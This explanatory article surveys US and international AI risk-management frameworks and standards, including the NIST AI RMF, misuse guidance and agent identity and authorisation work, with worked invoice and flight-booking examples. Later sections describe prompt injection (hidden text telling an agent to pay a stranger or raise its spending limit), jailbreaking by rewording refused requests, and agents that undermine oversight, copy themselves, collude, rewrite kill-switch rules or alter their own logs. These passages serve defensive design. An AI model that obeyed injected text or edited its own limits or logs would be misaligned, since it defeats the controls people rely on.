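# Government risk-management frameworks and safety standards for autonomous and frontier AI systems

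## What are AI risk-management frameworks and safety standards, and who writes them?

AI risk-management frameworks and safety standards are documents that set out how an organisation should find, measure and reduce the harm its AI systems might do. Government institutes write some of them, and standards bodies, whose committees draw heavily on industry, write others. Most are voluntary, although a voluntary document can gain considerable legal and commercial weight. Much of the current drafting concerns frontier models and AI agents. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with limited human supervision.

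### Risk, and what autonomy does to it

The word "risk" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same definition in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, where risk combines an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences. NIST adapted this wording from ISO 31000, an international guideline on managing risks of any kind. NIST counts good consequences as well as bad ones, whereas the EU counts only harm.

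The simplest way to combine the two parts is to multiply them. Suppose a pump at a waterworks breaks down about once a year and each breakdown costs $10,000, while the dam upstream has a one-in-a-million chance each year of a collapse that would cost $10 billion. The expected loss from each is $10,000 a year, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. The operator can learn from the pump's failures and pay for them out of the budget, but nobody will ever observe enough collapses to check the one-in-a-million figure. Neither definition requires multiplication, which leaves room to give severe harms extra weight. Most worries about frontier models are about harms like the dam collapse, which are severe and too rare for their probability to be checked against experience.

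Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives, and residual risk is the risk that remains after its safeguards are in place. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so two companies can both follow its framework and accept very different chances of the same accident. NIST also cautions that failure to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is low or high.

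Autonomy affects both the probability and the severity of harm. An engineer might ask a model which valve setting would lower the pressure in a water main. The model may be wrong, but she reads its answer before touching anything. If she instead gives an agent the job of lowering the pressure across a whole district overnight, the agent spends several hours reading sensors, looking things up in manuals, writing and running control scripts, checking the results and trying again. A mistake could then open a valve before she has reviewed the decision.

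Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, a 100-step task is error-free about 37% of the time, and a 300-step task about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the 100-step figure rises to about 90%. Real steps are not independent, because an agent that checks its work can catch an earlier mistake, but it can also spend two hours building on something it misread in the first minute. The formula shows the direction of the effect but is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

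The engineer could read all 300 steps, but that would remove most of the reason for using an agent, so in practice she may see only a summary the agent wrote for her to read in the morning. Other protections are therefore needed, such as limits on what the agent can access or a monitor that can halt it. The AI Act's legal definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which includes both models that only answer questions and agents that take actions.

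### Kinds of document

| Kind | What it is | Binding? | Example from outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | A structured process for finding, measuring and treating risks, usually without pass marks | No | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework |
| Guideline | Advice on good practice in a particular task | No | A government's dietary guidelines |
| Profile | A version of a framework for one sector, technology or use | No | The Cybersecurity Framework's version for manufacturers |
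| Standard | An agreed document with requirements that someone can check a product or organisation against | Not by itself | The National Electrical Code |
| Law | Rules that a state enforces | Yes | A state's rule that new wiring must follow the Code |

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that its recommended actions "do not constitute a checklist", so an inspector cannot fail a company against the framework the way one can fail a house against the electrical code. Checking a product or organisation against a standard is called conformity assessment, and either the maker or an outside body may do it.

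The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) notes that people often confuse a standard with a "technical regulation", the trade-law term for a mandatory product rule. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines a standard as a document from a recognised body "with which compliance is not mandatory". Teaching material on the agreement from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) treats compliance as the only difference between the two, so their wording can be identical.

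The National Electrical Code is one text that plays both roles. Insurance, electrical and architectural organisations issued it together in 1897, and according to IEEE's *National electric code*, a reference page from the engineers' association, it has been revised every three years. It is not a federal law, but it is binding where a state, county or city adopts it. FEMA's *National Electric Code (NEC)*, a training page from the US emergency-management agency, says all 50 states have adopted it, which slightly oversimplifies the situation. IAEI Magazine's *U.S. Electrical Codes & Regulations (2017 Update)* (2017) sorted the states into three groups: some, such as Minnesota, enforced the code statewide; others, such as Alabama, let local authorities adopt their own codes; and the rest left adoption entirely to local authorities.

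### Who writes them

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce with no regulatory powers, is the author that comes up most often. People loosely use "NIST standards" for everything it publishes, from formal Federal Information Processing Standards to special publications and reports. IEEE's *Nist Standards* explains that some statutes require federal agencies to comply, while states and companies mostly adopt the documents because they trust NIST's technical judgement. NIST describes its role in AI as a "neutral convener" for organisations that disagree.

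Government testing bodies, by contrast, run the models and report what the models can do. The American one is part of NIST. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, and NIST's news pages list its work on the Chinese systems DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It has run joint tests with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

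CAISI also represents US interests abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and it works with NIST staff to secure US dominance of international standards. Promoting US industry can conflict with CAISI's job of measuring models when the model comes from a competitor.

Standards bodies are the oldest of these authors. The American system is unusually decentralised. Private associations such as the National Fire Protection Association write the standards, and ANSI recognises them. Britain has a single national body, BSI, and in Europe the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards for many countries. The main international authors are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national bodies, and they publish jointly on AI under the label ISO/IEC.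 International standards tend to shape national ones. According to the International Trade Administration, a US agency that helps exporters, a voluntary World Trade Organization code of good practice calls for national bodies to base their standards on international ones, except where those would be ineffective or inappropriate.

### "Super intelligence" and the centre with three names

The term "super intelligence" in CAISSI's name dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), stresses that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep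 the old term, and that "SI" in the order means exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, which includes spam filters.

Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A federal guideline on "SI" therefore need not concern superhuman systems. Agencies have not completely switched to the new term. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and "AI" in the titles of half the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about super intelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

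*AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) notes that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible amendments to existing statutes. Until Congress acts on such a proposal, companies will see "SI" in federal guidance and "AI" in the laws and contracts that bind them.

The testing centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) told its staff and visitors that the centre would stay within NIST. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the September 2026 order. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name but kept its initials. The US AISI and UK AISI named in an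 early NIST notice of a joint test are therefore the same two organisations as the CAISI and UK AISI named in a later one.

### From concept note to final text

NIST often begins with a concept note, a short paper that outlines what a document might cover and invites interested people to help. It sets no requirements. NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page lists a concept note for a profile of the AI Risk Management Framework on critical infrastructure. A public draft follows, with a deadline for comments. CAISSI, for example, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains at a task with an AI system's help. Staff then revise the text and may release a second draft, as the AI Safety Institute once did with a set of guidelines, before publishing a final version. Final versions can also be revised,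 and NIST is now revising version 1.0 of its AI framework, from 2023.

NIST decides what to do with the comments it receives, whereas in a standards body the members decide. At ISO and IEC, national members vote on whether to start a project and later on the text. The International Trade Administration describes a trade code that gives interested parties in other countries at least 60 days to comment before a body adopts a standard. The technical committees for the 2014 edition of the electrical code dealt with 3,745 proposed changes and 1,625 public comments, according to ESFI's *The National Electrical Code (NEC)*, a page from an electrical-safety charity.

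That pace works better for wiring than for AI. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. A 60-day comment period that opened with the first release would have closed after the second. Drafters can respond by specifying processes, such as how a company should test its models, rather than the features of particular models, but compliance is then harder to check.

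### How voluntary documents gain force

Neither NIST nor ISO can fine a company that ignores its advice. Their documents get their force from others who choose to rely on them, especially regulators. A 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, requires US agencies to use private-sector standards wherever possible instead of writing their own, according to NIST's guide to standards law. *U.S. Standards System*, a guide on the StandardsPortal website, describes several ways agencies can do this. An agency can incorporate a standard into its regulations by reference, as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration did with the electrical code. More commonly, it edits the standard and proposes the edited version as a rule. It can also accept the standard as one way of complying with a regulation, or treat it as guidance, in which case a firm that follows the standard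 may still violate the underlying regulation.

Sometimes an agency decides that a voluntary standard makes a regulation unnecessary. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has worked with industry on more than 300 voluntary standards, including some for devices that reduce the risk of electric shock. NIST's *Use of Standards by U.S. Federal Agencies* links to a database of the standards that federal regulations cite. Incorporating a standard by reference works best when an inspector can tell by looking at an item whether it complies, so a framework without pass/fail criteria is hard to use in this way.

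Buyers can require AI suppliers to meet a standard even when no law does. CAISSI, under its earlier name, signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems before agencies buy them. Private buyers, such as hospitals and electricity companies, can copy a standard's requirements into their contracts with suppliers. A supplier that doesn't meet them is then in breach of contract, whether or not the standard itself is legally binding.

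Courts give voluntary documents weight less directly. In a negligence case, a judge or jury must usually decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and they can measure the defendant's conduct against a widely accepted standard. Prosecutors reason similarly. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how its prosecutors will assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations, but that the department cites a voluntary document in it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

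Under the guidance, prosecutors may give a company credit for a risk-based programme even if the programme failed to prevent misconduct. They will want to know what the company's AI has authority to do and how managers learn of incidents. Telling the system to "follow the law" will not be enough. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force on the subject, urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". No statute requires these steps, but a company under investigation will have a reason to show that it took them.

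## How does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework work?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* describes what an organisation that manages its AI risks well has in place. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released it in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. Its core has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome. Map 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST leaves the organisation to decide how to achieve the outcome and what its risk tolerances should be.

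| Function | What goes in | What the organisation does | What record comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Laws, existing policies, the leadership's attitude to risk | Assigns responsibility, trains staff, makes rules for suppliers and for retiring old systems | Policies, a list of roles, an inventory of AI systems |
| Map | The system's purpose, users and components; past incidents | Describes the setting and estimates how likely and how large each impact is | A list of risks and a first decision on whether to go ahead |
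| Measure | The list of risks from Map | Chooses metrics, tests before and during use, brings in assessors who did not build the system | Test results with their uncertainty, and a note of risks that nobody could measure |
| Manage | The test results and the tolerance | Reduces, transfers, avoids or accepts each risk, and plans for incidents | A treatment plan, a statement of residual risk, an incident log |

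Govern covers the whole organisation, while the other functions can apply to one AI system at a time. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, move to Map, then to Measure or Manage, and return to earlier steps as the system or its surroundings change. An organisation may use only some of the subcategories.

Much of the work under Measure consists of testing a system for the seven characteristics that NIST associates with trustworthy AI:

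- valid and reliable (it does its intended job and keeps doing it)
- safe (it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment)
- secure and resilient (it withstands attacks and recovers from shocks)
- accountable and transparent (people can find out about the system and who answers for it)
- explainable and interpretable (people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means)
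- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a city government pays 40,000 invoices a year and wants to give most of the work to an AI agent. The agent would open each invoice that arrives by email, compare it with the purchase order and delivery receipt, and either approve the payment or pass the invoice to a clerk. All the figures in this example are invented.

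**Govern.** The city starts with its procurement law, audit rules and existing payment controls. It makes the finance director accountable for the agent's payments, adds the agent to its AI inventory and trains the clerks who will oversee it. Because an outside company supplies the model, the city also writes a plan for failures in that company's service. The city council then sets its tolerance for losses from forged invoices that the agent approves at no more than $20,000 a year on average and $10,000 in any one month.

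Under **Map**, staff write down what the agent is for, which systems it can reach and whom it could harm. The agent might pay the same invoice twice, or wrongly reject one from a small firm that needs the money that week. Someone might also hide instructions to the agent in an invoice, which is called prompt injection. The most expensive risk is a forged invoice. The city receives about 40 a year, for $25,000 on average, and the largest payment it ever makes is $2 million. Staff also consider whether ordinary matching software would do the job, since NIST wants organisations to weigh non-AI alternatives. They decide to proceed to testing.

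**Measure.** The city's internal auditors, who had no part in installing the agent, mix 200 forged invoices into a batch of real ones. The agent approves six of the forgeries, or 3%. With a sample of 200, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 6%. At 3%, the 40 forgeries that arrive each year would lead to 1.2 wrongful payments, costing about $30,000. That is over the council's limit, and nothing yet stops the agent from approving a forged invoice for $2 million. The auditors also record that they could not measure how quickly forgers would learn what fools the agent.

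At this stage the city runs into a conflict between two of the seven characteristics, privacy and fairness. It wants to know whether the agent wrongly rejects some groups of suppliers more often than others. Many suppliers are sole traders, so the city protects their privacy by adding random noise to the counts it gives its analysts, typically changing each by about three. Across all suppliers, the agent wrongly rejected 400 of 10,000 invoices, and an error of three makes no practical difference to that rate. In one neighbourhood, however, it wrongly rejected 4 of 50. The analysts might see a 1 or a 7, a rate of 2% or 14%, against 4% citywide, so they cannot tell whether the agent treats these suppliers better or worse than the rest. Adding less noise would let them tell, but they would also learn more about individual traders. NIST describes this kind of conflict, in which privacy techniques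 reduce accuracy when data are sparse. It adds that analysis can reveal the trade-off, but that resolving it depends on the values at stake.

**Manage.** To reduce the forgery risk, the city lets the agent approve invoices only up to $5,000 and has a clerk handle the rest. Ten of the 40 yearly forgeries fall below that limit and average $3,000 each, so the expected loss drops to 10 × 3% × $3,000, or $900 a year. At the pessimistic rate of 6%, it would be $1,800.

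A forger who learns of the limit could split one large forgery into twenty small ones, and wording that fools the agent once will probably fool it again. The city therefore also limits the agent to paying a total of $10,000 a month to bank accounts the city has not paid before, because a forger needs the money to go to such an account. Clerks can also suspend the agent with a switch.

NIST does not prescribe a form for the resulting record. Many organisations use a risk register, a list with an entry for each risk. The city's entry for "agent approves a forged invoice", with the finance director as its owner, could look like this:

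| | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.2 a year | 0.3 a year |
| Severity | $25,000 on average, $2 million at worst | $3,000 on average, $10,000 a month at worst |
| Expected loss | $30,000 a year | $900 a year |
| Tolerance | $20,000 a year, $10,000 in any month | $20,000 a year, $10,000 in any month |
| Decision | Do not deploy | Deploy, and repeat the test after every model update |

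The $900 is the least certain number in the table because, unlike the monthly cap, it assumes that forgers will behave as they did before the agent arrived. The larger forgeries now go to clerks, who also miss some, and that risk needs its own entry.

The draft NIST publication *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) explains how registers of technology risks can feed into a risk profile for the whole organisation. According to the NIST bulletin *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other kinds of risk. The council could then compare the risk of forged invoices with the risk of flood damage when it draws up the budget.

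### Additions for generative AI and misuse

The 2023 framework covers every kind of AI system and contains little specific to chatbots or image generators. NIST filled part of that gap on 26 July 2024 with the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). The profile keeps the four functions, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and suggests actions to address them. The risks include "confabulation", the confident production of false statements, and information security, which covers prompt injection. The city's staff would therefore have found the hidden-text trick in the profile but not in the original framework. The profile is final, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still lists the 2024 version.

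On the same day, NIST issued a first draft of separate guidance on deliberate misuse, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). NIST published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, in January 2025. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. These tasks include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and finding and exploiting software flaws.

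The draft sets seven objectives, mainly for the company that first develops the model. The developer should:

1. identify how people might misuse the model
2. plan how to manage that risk
3. protect the model from theft and other unauthorised access, if necessary
4. measure the risk of misuse that comes with deploying the model
5. put safeguards in place before deployment
6. watch for misuse and respond to it
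7. disclose how it does all this

The draft NIST AI 800-1 focuses on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. A model that repeats a recipe from a library book adds little, but one that can work out why a novice's experiment keeps failing may add a lot. NIST acknowledges that this risk is hard to measure. Testers cannot ethically act out some attacks, a model that looks dangerous on an inexpensive benchmark may look harmless in a realistic trial, and a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply once the user rewords it. The draft excludes accidental harm, so it does not apply if the city's agent pays the wrong firm by mistake.

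NIST AI 800-1 has been a draft for more than two years. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reports that more than 70 experts commented on the first version, and sets a 15 March 2025 deadline for comments on the second. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, which tracks the draft, lists its status as "processing consultation". The draft took its definition of a dual-use model from an executive order that President Trump revoked five days after NIST released the second version, which may help explain the delay. NIST continues to work on the fourth objective, measurement, separately in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the draft on how much AI helps people with a task.

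### The revision of version 1.0

NIST is also revising the framework itself, but has announced no release date. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Diversity, equity and inclusion has its own category, Govern 3, on the make-up of the workforce. The closest match for climate change is Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and running models. These instructions would not change how the four functions work, and they do not concern risk tolerance. NIST could make broader changes at the same time, since it originally planned to hold a formal review by 2028.

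Two other projects could change how organisations use the framework before the revision does. One is the planned profile for critical infrastructure. The other is TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework for evaluating AI systems. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the activities central to the Measure function.

### The argument over thresholds

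Suppose a second city buys the same agent and gets the same test results, but its council sets a tolerance of $5 million a year and lets the agent approve every invoice without limits. This city has also assigned responsibility, listed its risks, tested the agent and recorded a decision, so both cities can truthfully tell an auditor that they follow the framework.

*Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing high-risk AI, makes this criticism of the NIST framework and also objects that companies are free to ignore it. The proposal credits NIST with giving people a common language for AI risk but argues that the framework can't replace binding regulation. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) raises the same issue about the misuse guidance and puts risk thresholds first among five changes it wants.

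Two passages in the framework come close to setting a limit. Measure 2.6 calls for evidence that a system's residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", but the organisation sets that tolerance. NIST also writes that development and deployment should stop safely where "catastrophic risks are present", though the developer decides whether this condition applies to its own model.

NIST argues that no single threshold could suit everyone. The framework is for organisations of any size in any sector, and a failure rate that is harmless in a film recommender would be intolerable in a ventilator. Tolerances also depend on laws and customs that differ between industries and change over time. NIST therefore tells organisations to follow their sector's existing limits and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. A threshold set in January 2023 would also have become outdated,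 because hardly anyone was then letting AI agents make payments.

Banking is one example of this division of labour. The OCC (2026), the US national bank regulator, has given its examiners a supervisory framework for banks' use of AI, including in payments, with illustrative risk tiers for agents. A bank with an invoice agent like the city's can consult the OCC framework on points the NIST framework does not settle.

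The reply is convincing for systems within one well-regulated sector but less so for frontier models, because a single model may serve banks, hospitals and water companies at once, and none of those sectors' limits were written with the model's developer in mind. A developer that accepts a small chance of helping someone make a weapon also imposes that risk largely on people who had no say. When the second city sets its tolerance at $5 million, by contrast, its own taxpayers bear the loss and can vote the council out. NIST concedes that a framework like its own may not yet work in settings where nobody has settled how to specify a risk tolerance.

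### Evidence from use

In 2023 NIST promised to work with others on ways to evaluate whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and to share the results. There is still little research on this question. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) judged that companies' implementation of such recommended practices was "sporadic and selective at best". They warned that, at worst, it could give harmful practices an appearance of legitimacy. They proposed a maturity model, a scale for grading an organisation's progress, based on the NIST framework.

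The most detailed test so far used simulated staff. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, gave the framework to GPT-5.5 and had it play four roles at a consumer lender, from senior executive down to the owner of a single system. The lender used a conventional model to score loan applicants in half of the runs, and a language-model "copilot" to help staff assess them in the other half. Each role faced three difficult situations with each system, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. Five runs of every combination produced 120 responses, which a language model scored.

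All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role and for turning the framework into suitable tasks. Only 57 got full marks for what the researchers call governance value, which required, among other things, that the work reach someone with the authority to act on it. Only 22 described a convincing way to reduce the risk, 17 for the scoring model and 5 for the copilot. None of the 20 responses to the situation where staff had gradually come to rely too heavily on the copilot described one.

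Simons and Broniatowski do not present this as a prediction of how real lenders behave. Part of the result also follows from the study's design. Responses scored higher for links to authority, which executives have, so it is not surprising that all 30 executive responses showed governance value and only 3 of the 30 from system owners did. The gap between the two systems is more informative. People can adjust a scoring model's thresholds and error rates, whereas much of a copilot's risk comes from how people use it. The city's agent has both kinds of risk. The city can easily set and check the agent's spending limit, but the framework gives it less help if its clerks stop reading the invoices the agent passes to them.

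### Adapting the framework to agents

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to extend the framework to systems that NIST did not have in mind in 2023. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for developers of large general-purpose models. In February 2026 a group from the same Berkeley centre, including Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman, published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. They argue that approaches centred on the model cannot adequately deal with systems that make their own decisions and pursue sub-goals, according to *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (PPC Land, 2026). The profile covers agents that undermine human oversight, copy themselves or collude with other agents, and false information that spreads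 from agent to agent.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that these risks are real but finds the proposed controls inadequate. It argues that the profile still relies on the model-centred approach that the profile's own writers criticise, and that its controls assume away the problem they are supposed to solve. For example, a kill switch is of little use if the agent can rewrite the rules that govern it.

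The objection applies to the invoice agent if its $5,000 limit sits in a settings file that it has permission to edit. Hidden text in an invoice might then cause the agent to raise the limit. The city can prevent this by enforcing both limits in the payment system, under a password that the agent does not have. Neither the agent nor a forger who has fooled it could then raise them, although the agent could still approve bad invoices for smaller amounts.

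## What standards are being written for AI agents?

Much of the US standards work on AI agents in 2026 has concerned access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what. The city in the invoice example used access control when it enforced its payment limits in a separate system, outside the agent's control.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISSI, under its earlier name CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The announcement, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, sets out three pillars:

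1. helping industry develop standards for agents, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies
2. supporting open-source protocols for agents (a protocol is a set of rules for how programs exchange messages)
3. advancing research on the security and identity of agents

The aims are partly commercial. NIST expects companies to hesitate to adopt agents they don't trust, and it worries that agents from different makers won't be able to work together.

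In January CAISI had already issued a formal request for information on agent security. Its topics included attacks specific to agents, human oversight, secure development and incident response, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The comment period closed on 9 March, and NIST has since published an overview of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues.

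A separate digest, the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), found wide agreement that each agent needs its own verifiable credentials and narrow permissions, which its owner can withdraw at machine speed. Respondents also agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some respondents have a commercial interest in what they proposed. Okta, which asked for "first-class digital identities" for agents, sells identity software, and GoDaddy, which proposed a naming system for agents based on internet domains, sells domain names. Still, their advice is close to what security engineers have long recommended for human users.

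CAISI also scheduled online listening sessions for April on what keeps organisations in finance, health care and education from adopting AI. It planned to use what it heard to choose concrete projects.

Work on agent identity has gone furthest. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples from commercial products and publishes the details as practice guides. Their concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a November conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and the centre accepts further feedback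 on a rolling basis. The demonstration is still being planned.

NIST has also published two blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future*, from August, describes the mistakes that organisations are making with agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), from October, sets out design principles.

### How an agent gets its authority

Suppose Priya asks her company's booking agent to find a flight to Denver for no more than $600. The booking agent chooses a flight, then calls a payment agent that the finance department runs. The people and figures in this example are invented, but NIST is considering the methods.

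The company must first be able to distinguish the booking agent from Priya. If she gives the agent her password, every system it uses will record its actions as hers. NIST reports that this practice has quickly become common. It wants organisations to treat each agent as a separate entity, with an identifier and credentials that link it to the person or system operating it.

One candidate method is SPIFFE, a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs. When the booking agent starts, SPIFFE's companion software checks facts about the program, such as which machine it is running on, against a register. If they match, it issues the agent a short-lived certificate that other systems can verify. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry paper, proposes also binding the identity to a signature of the agent's current code and model.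 Other systems would recheck the identity at every critical operation, so an agent that someone had tampered with would fail.

Next, the agent needs authority to act for Priya. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for sharing access, she signs in to the company's authorisation server and approves the request, without giving the agent her password. The server then gives the booking agent a token, a piece of signed data that can specify what the agent may do, which service should accept the token and when it expires.

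Ordinary OAuth permissions are often as broad as "make bookings". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the token specify one flight to Denver at up to $600. A basic "bearer" token also works for whoever holds it, including a thief. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, requires the agent to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

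The booking agent now finds a $540 fare and needs the payment agent's help. It could pass on its own token, but the payment agent would then be able to make bookings too. The safer course is for the booking agent to ask the authorisation server for a new token that covers only this payment. NIST's term for this narrowing is attenuation. If *A* stands for the set of things each party may do on this trip, the rule is:

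*A*(payment agent) ⊆ *A*(booking agent) ⊆ *A*(Priya)

The rule holds only if Priya herself has the right to pay for flights, even when the finance department's software makes the payment.

| | May do | Spending limit | Authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Book and pay for business travel, read company files | $5,000 a month | When she leaves the job |
| Booking agent | Search flights, reserve one seat to Denver, request and authorise one payment | $600 | After an hour |
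| Payment agent | Pay one airline for one reservation | $540 | After one use or five minutes |

Short token lifetimes matter most when something goes wrong. If Priya cancels the trip two minutes after the payment agent receives its token, and the bank's system doesn't check with the authorisation server, the token will work for another three minutes. A stolen year-long key could work for months. Checking every token with the server would remove the three-minute delay, but it would slow transactions and stop all payments whenever the server is down.

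Finally, the systems involved log what happened. A useful entry would show that the payment agent paid the airline $540 at 14:07, that the booking agent requested the payment, and that Priya had approved one trip to Denver for up to $600. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes two industry coalitions asking for logs that clearly separate what the human intended from what the agent did. If the agent picked a 6 a.m. departure, Priya's manager should be able to see that she never asked for one. Booth and colleagues also ask how to make such logs tamper-proof, which matters because an agent with access to its own log could otherwise alter it.

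### Where the method runs out

The example is easy because one company runs both agents and the authorisation server. If the payment agent belonged to another firm, that firm's server might have no record of Priya and would have to trust what the first company said about her. More agents would add more such dependencies. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, drawing on a post by the identity company WorkOS, calls delegation through several agents the unresolved hard problem. The NCCoE will start with agents inside organisations and may address agents from untrusted outside sources later.

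Agents used by private customers are harder still to identify. An airline can't make a traveller register her agent, and if she has given the agent her password, the airline may not be able to tell the two apart. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that link agents to their users. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

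Asking a human to approve each of an agent's steps offers limited protection. Attackers already exploit people's impatience by sending login requests to a victim's phone until the victim taps "approve". If an agent interrupts a user 15 times while booking one flight, the user would similarly get into the habit of approving requests just to make them stop. NIST calls this consent fatigue and mentions approved "flight plans" as one possible remedy, in which the user reviews the agent's intended actions once, at the start.

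### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the user types text designed to override the model's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants that text where the model will later read it, such as in an email or on a web page.

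Text planted by an attacker may cause a chatbot to give a bad answer, which its user can ignore, but an agent may act on the text with all its permissions. The attacker can then effectively use those permissions without stealing a password. Security engineers therefore care a great deal about what an agent is allowed to do, as well as how often attackers can fool its model.

Suppose an attacker hides text in a flight-comparison page, instructing the booking agent to send a $600 "reservation fee" to a stranger's account. If the agent were using Priya's password, the attacker might get the $600 and then try to get into the company's files. With the tokens in the table, the agent can't read those files. The payment also fails if the authorisation server issues payment tokens only for airlines on an approved list.

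The attacker can still do harm within the limits. The hidden text might steer the agent to a $590 flight when a $400 one was available, or get it to include Priya's travel dates in a web request that the attacker can see. Every identity check would pass, because the genuine agent would be using a valid token. A reader commenting on NIST's August post made the same objection, that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

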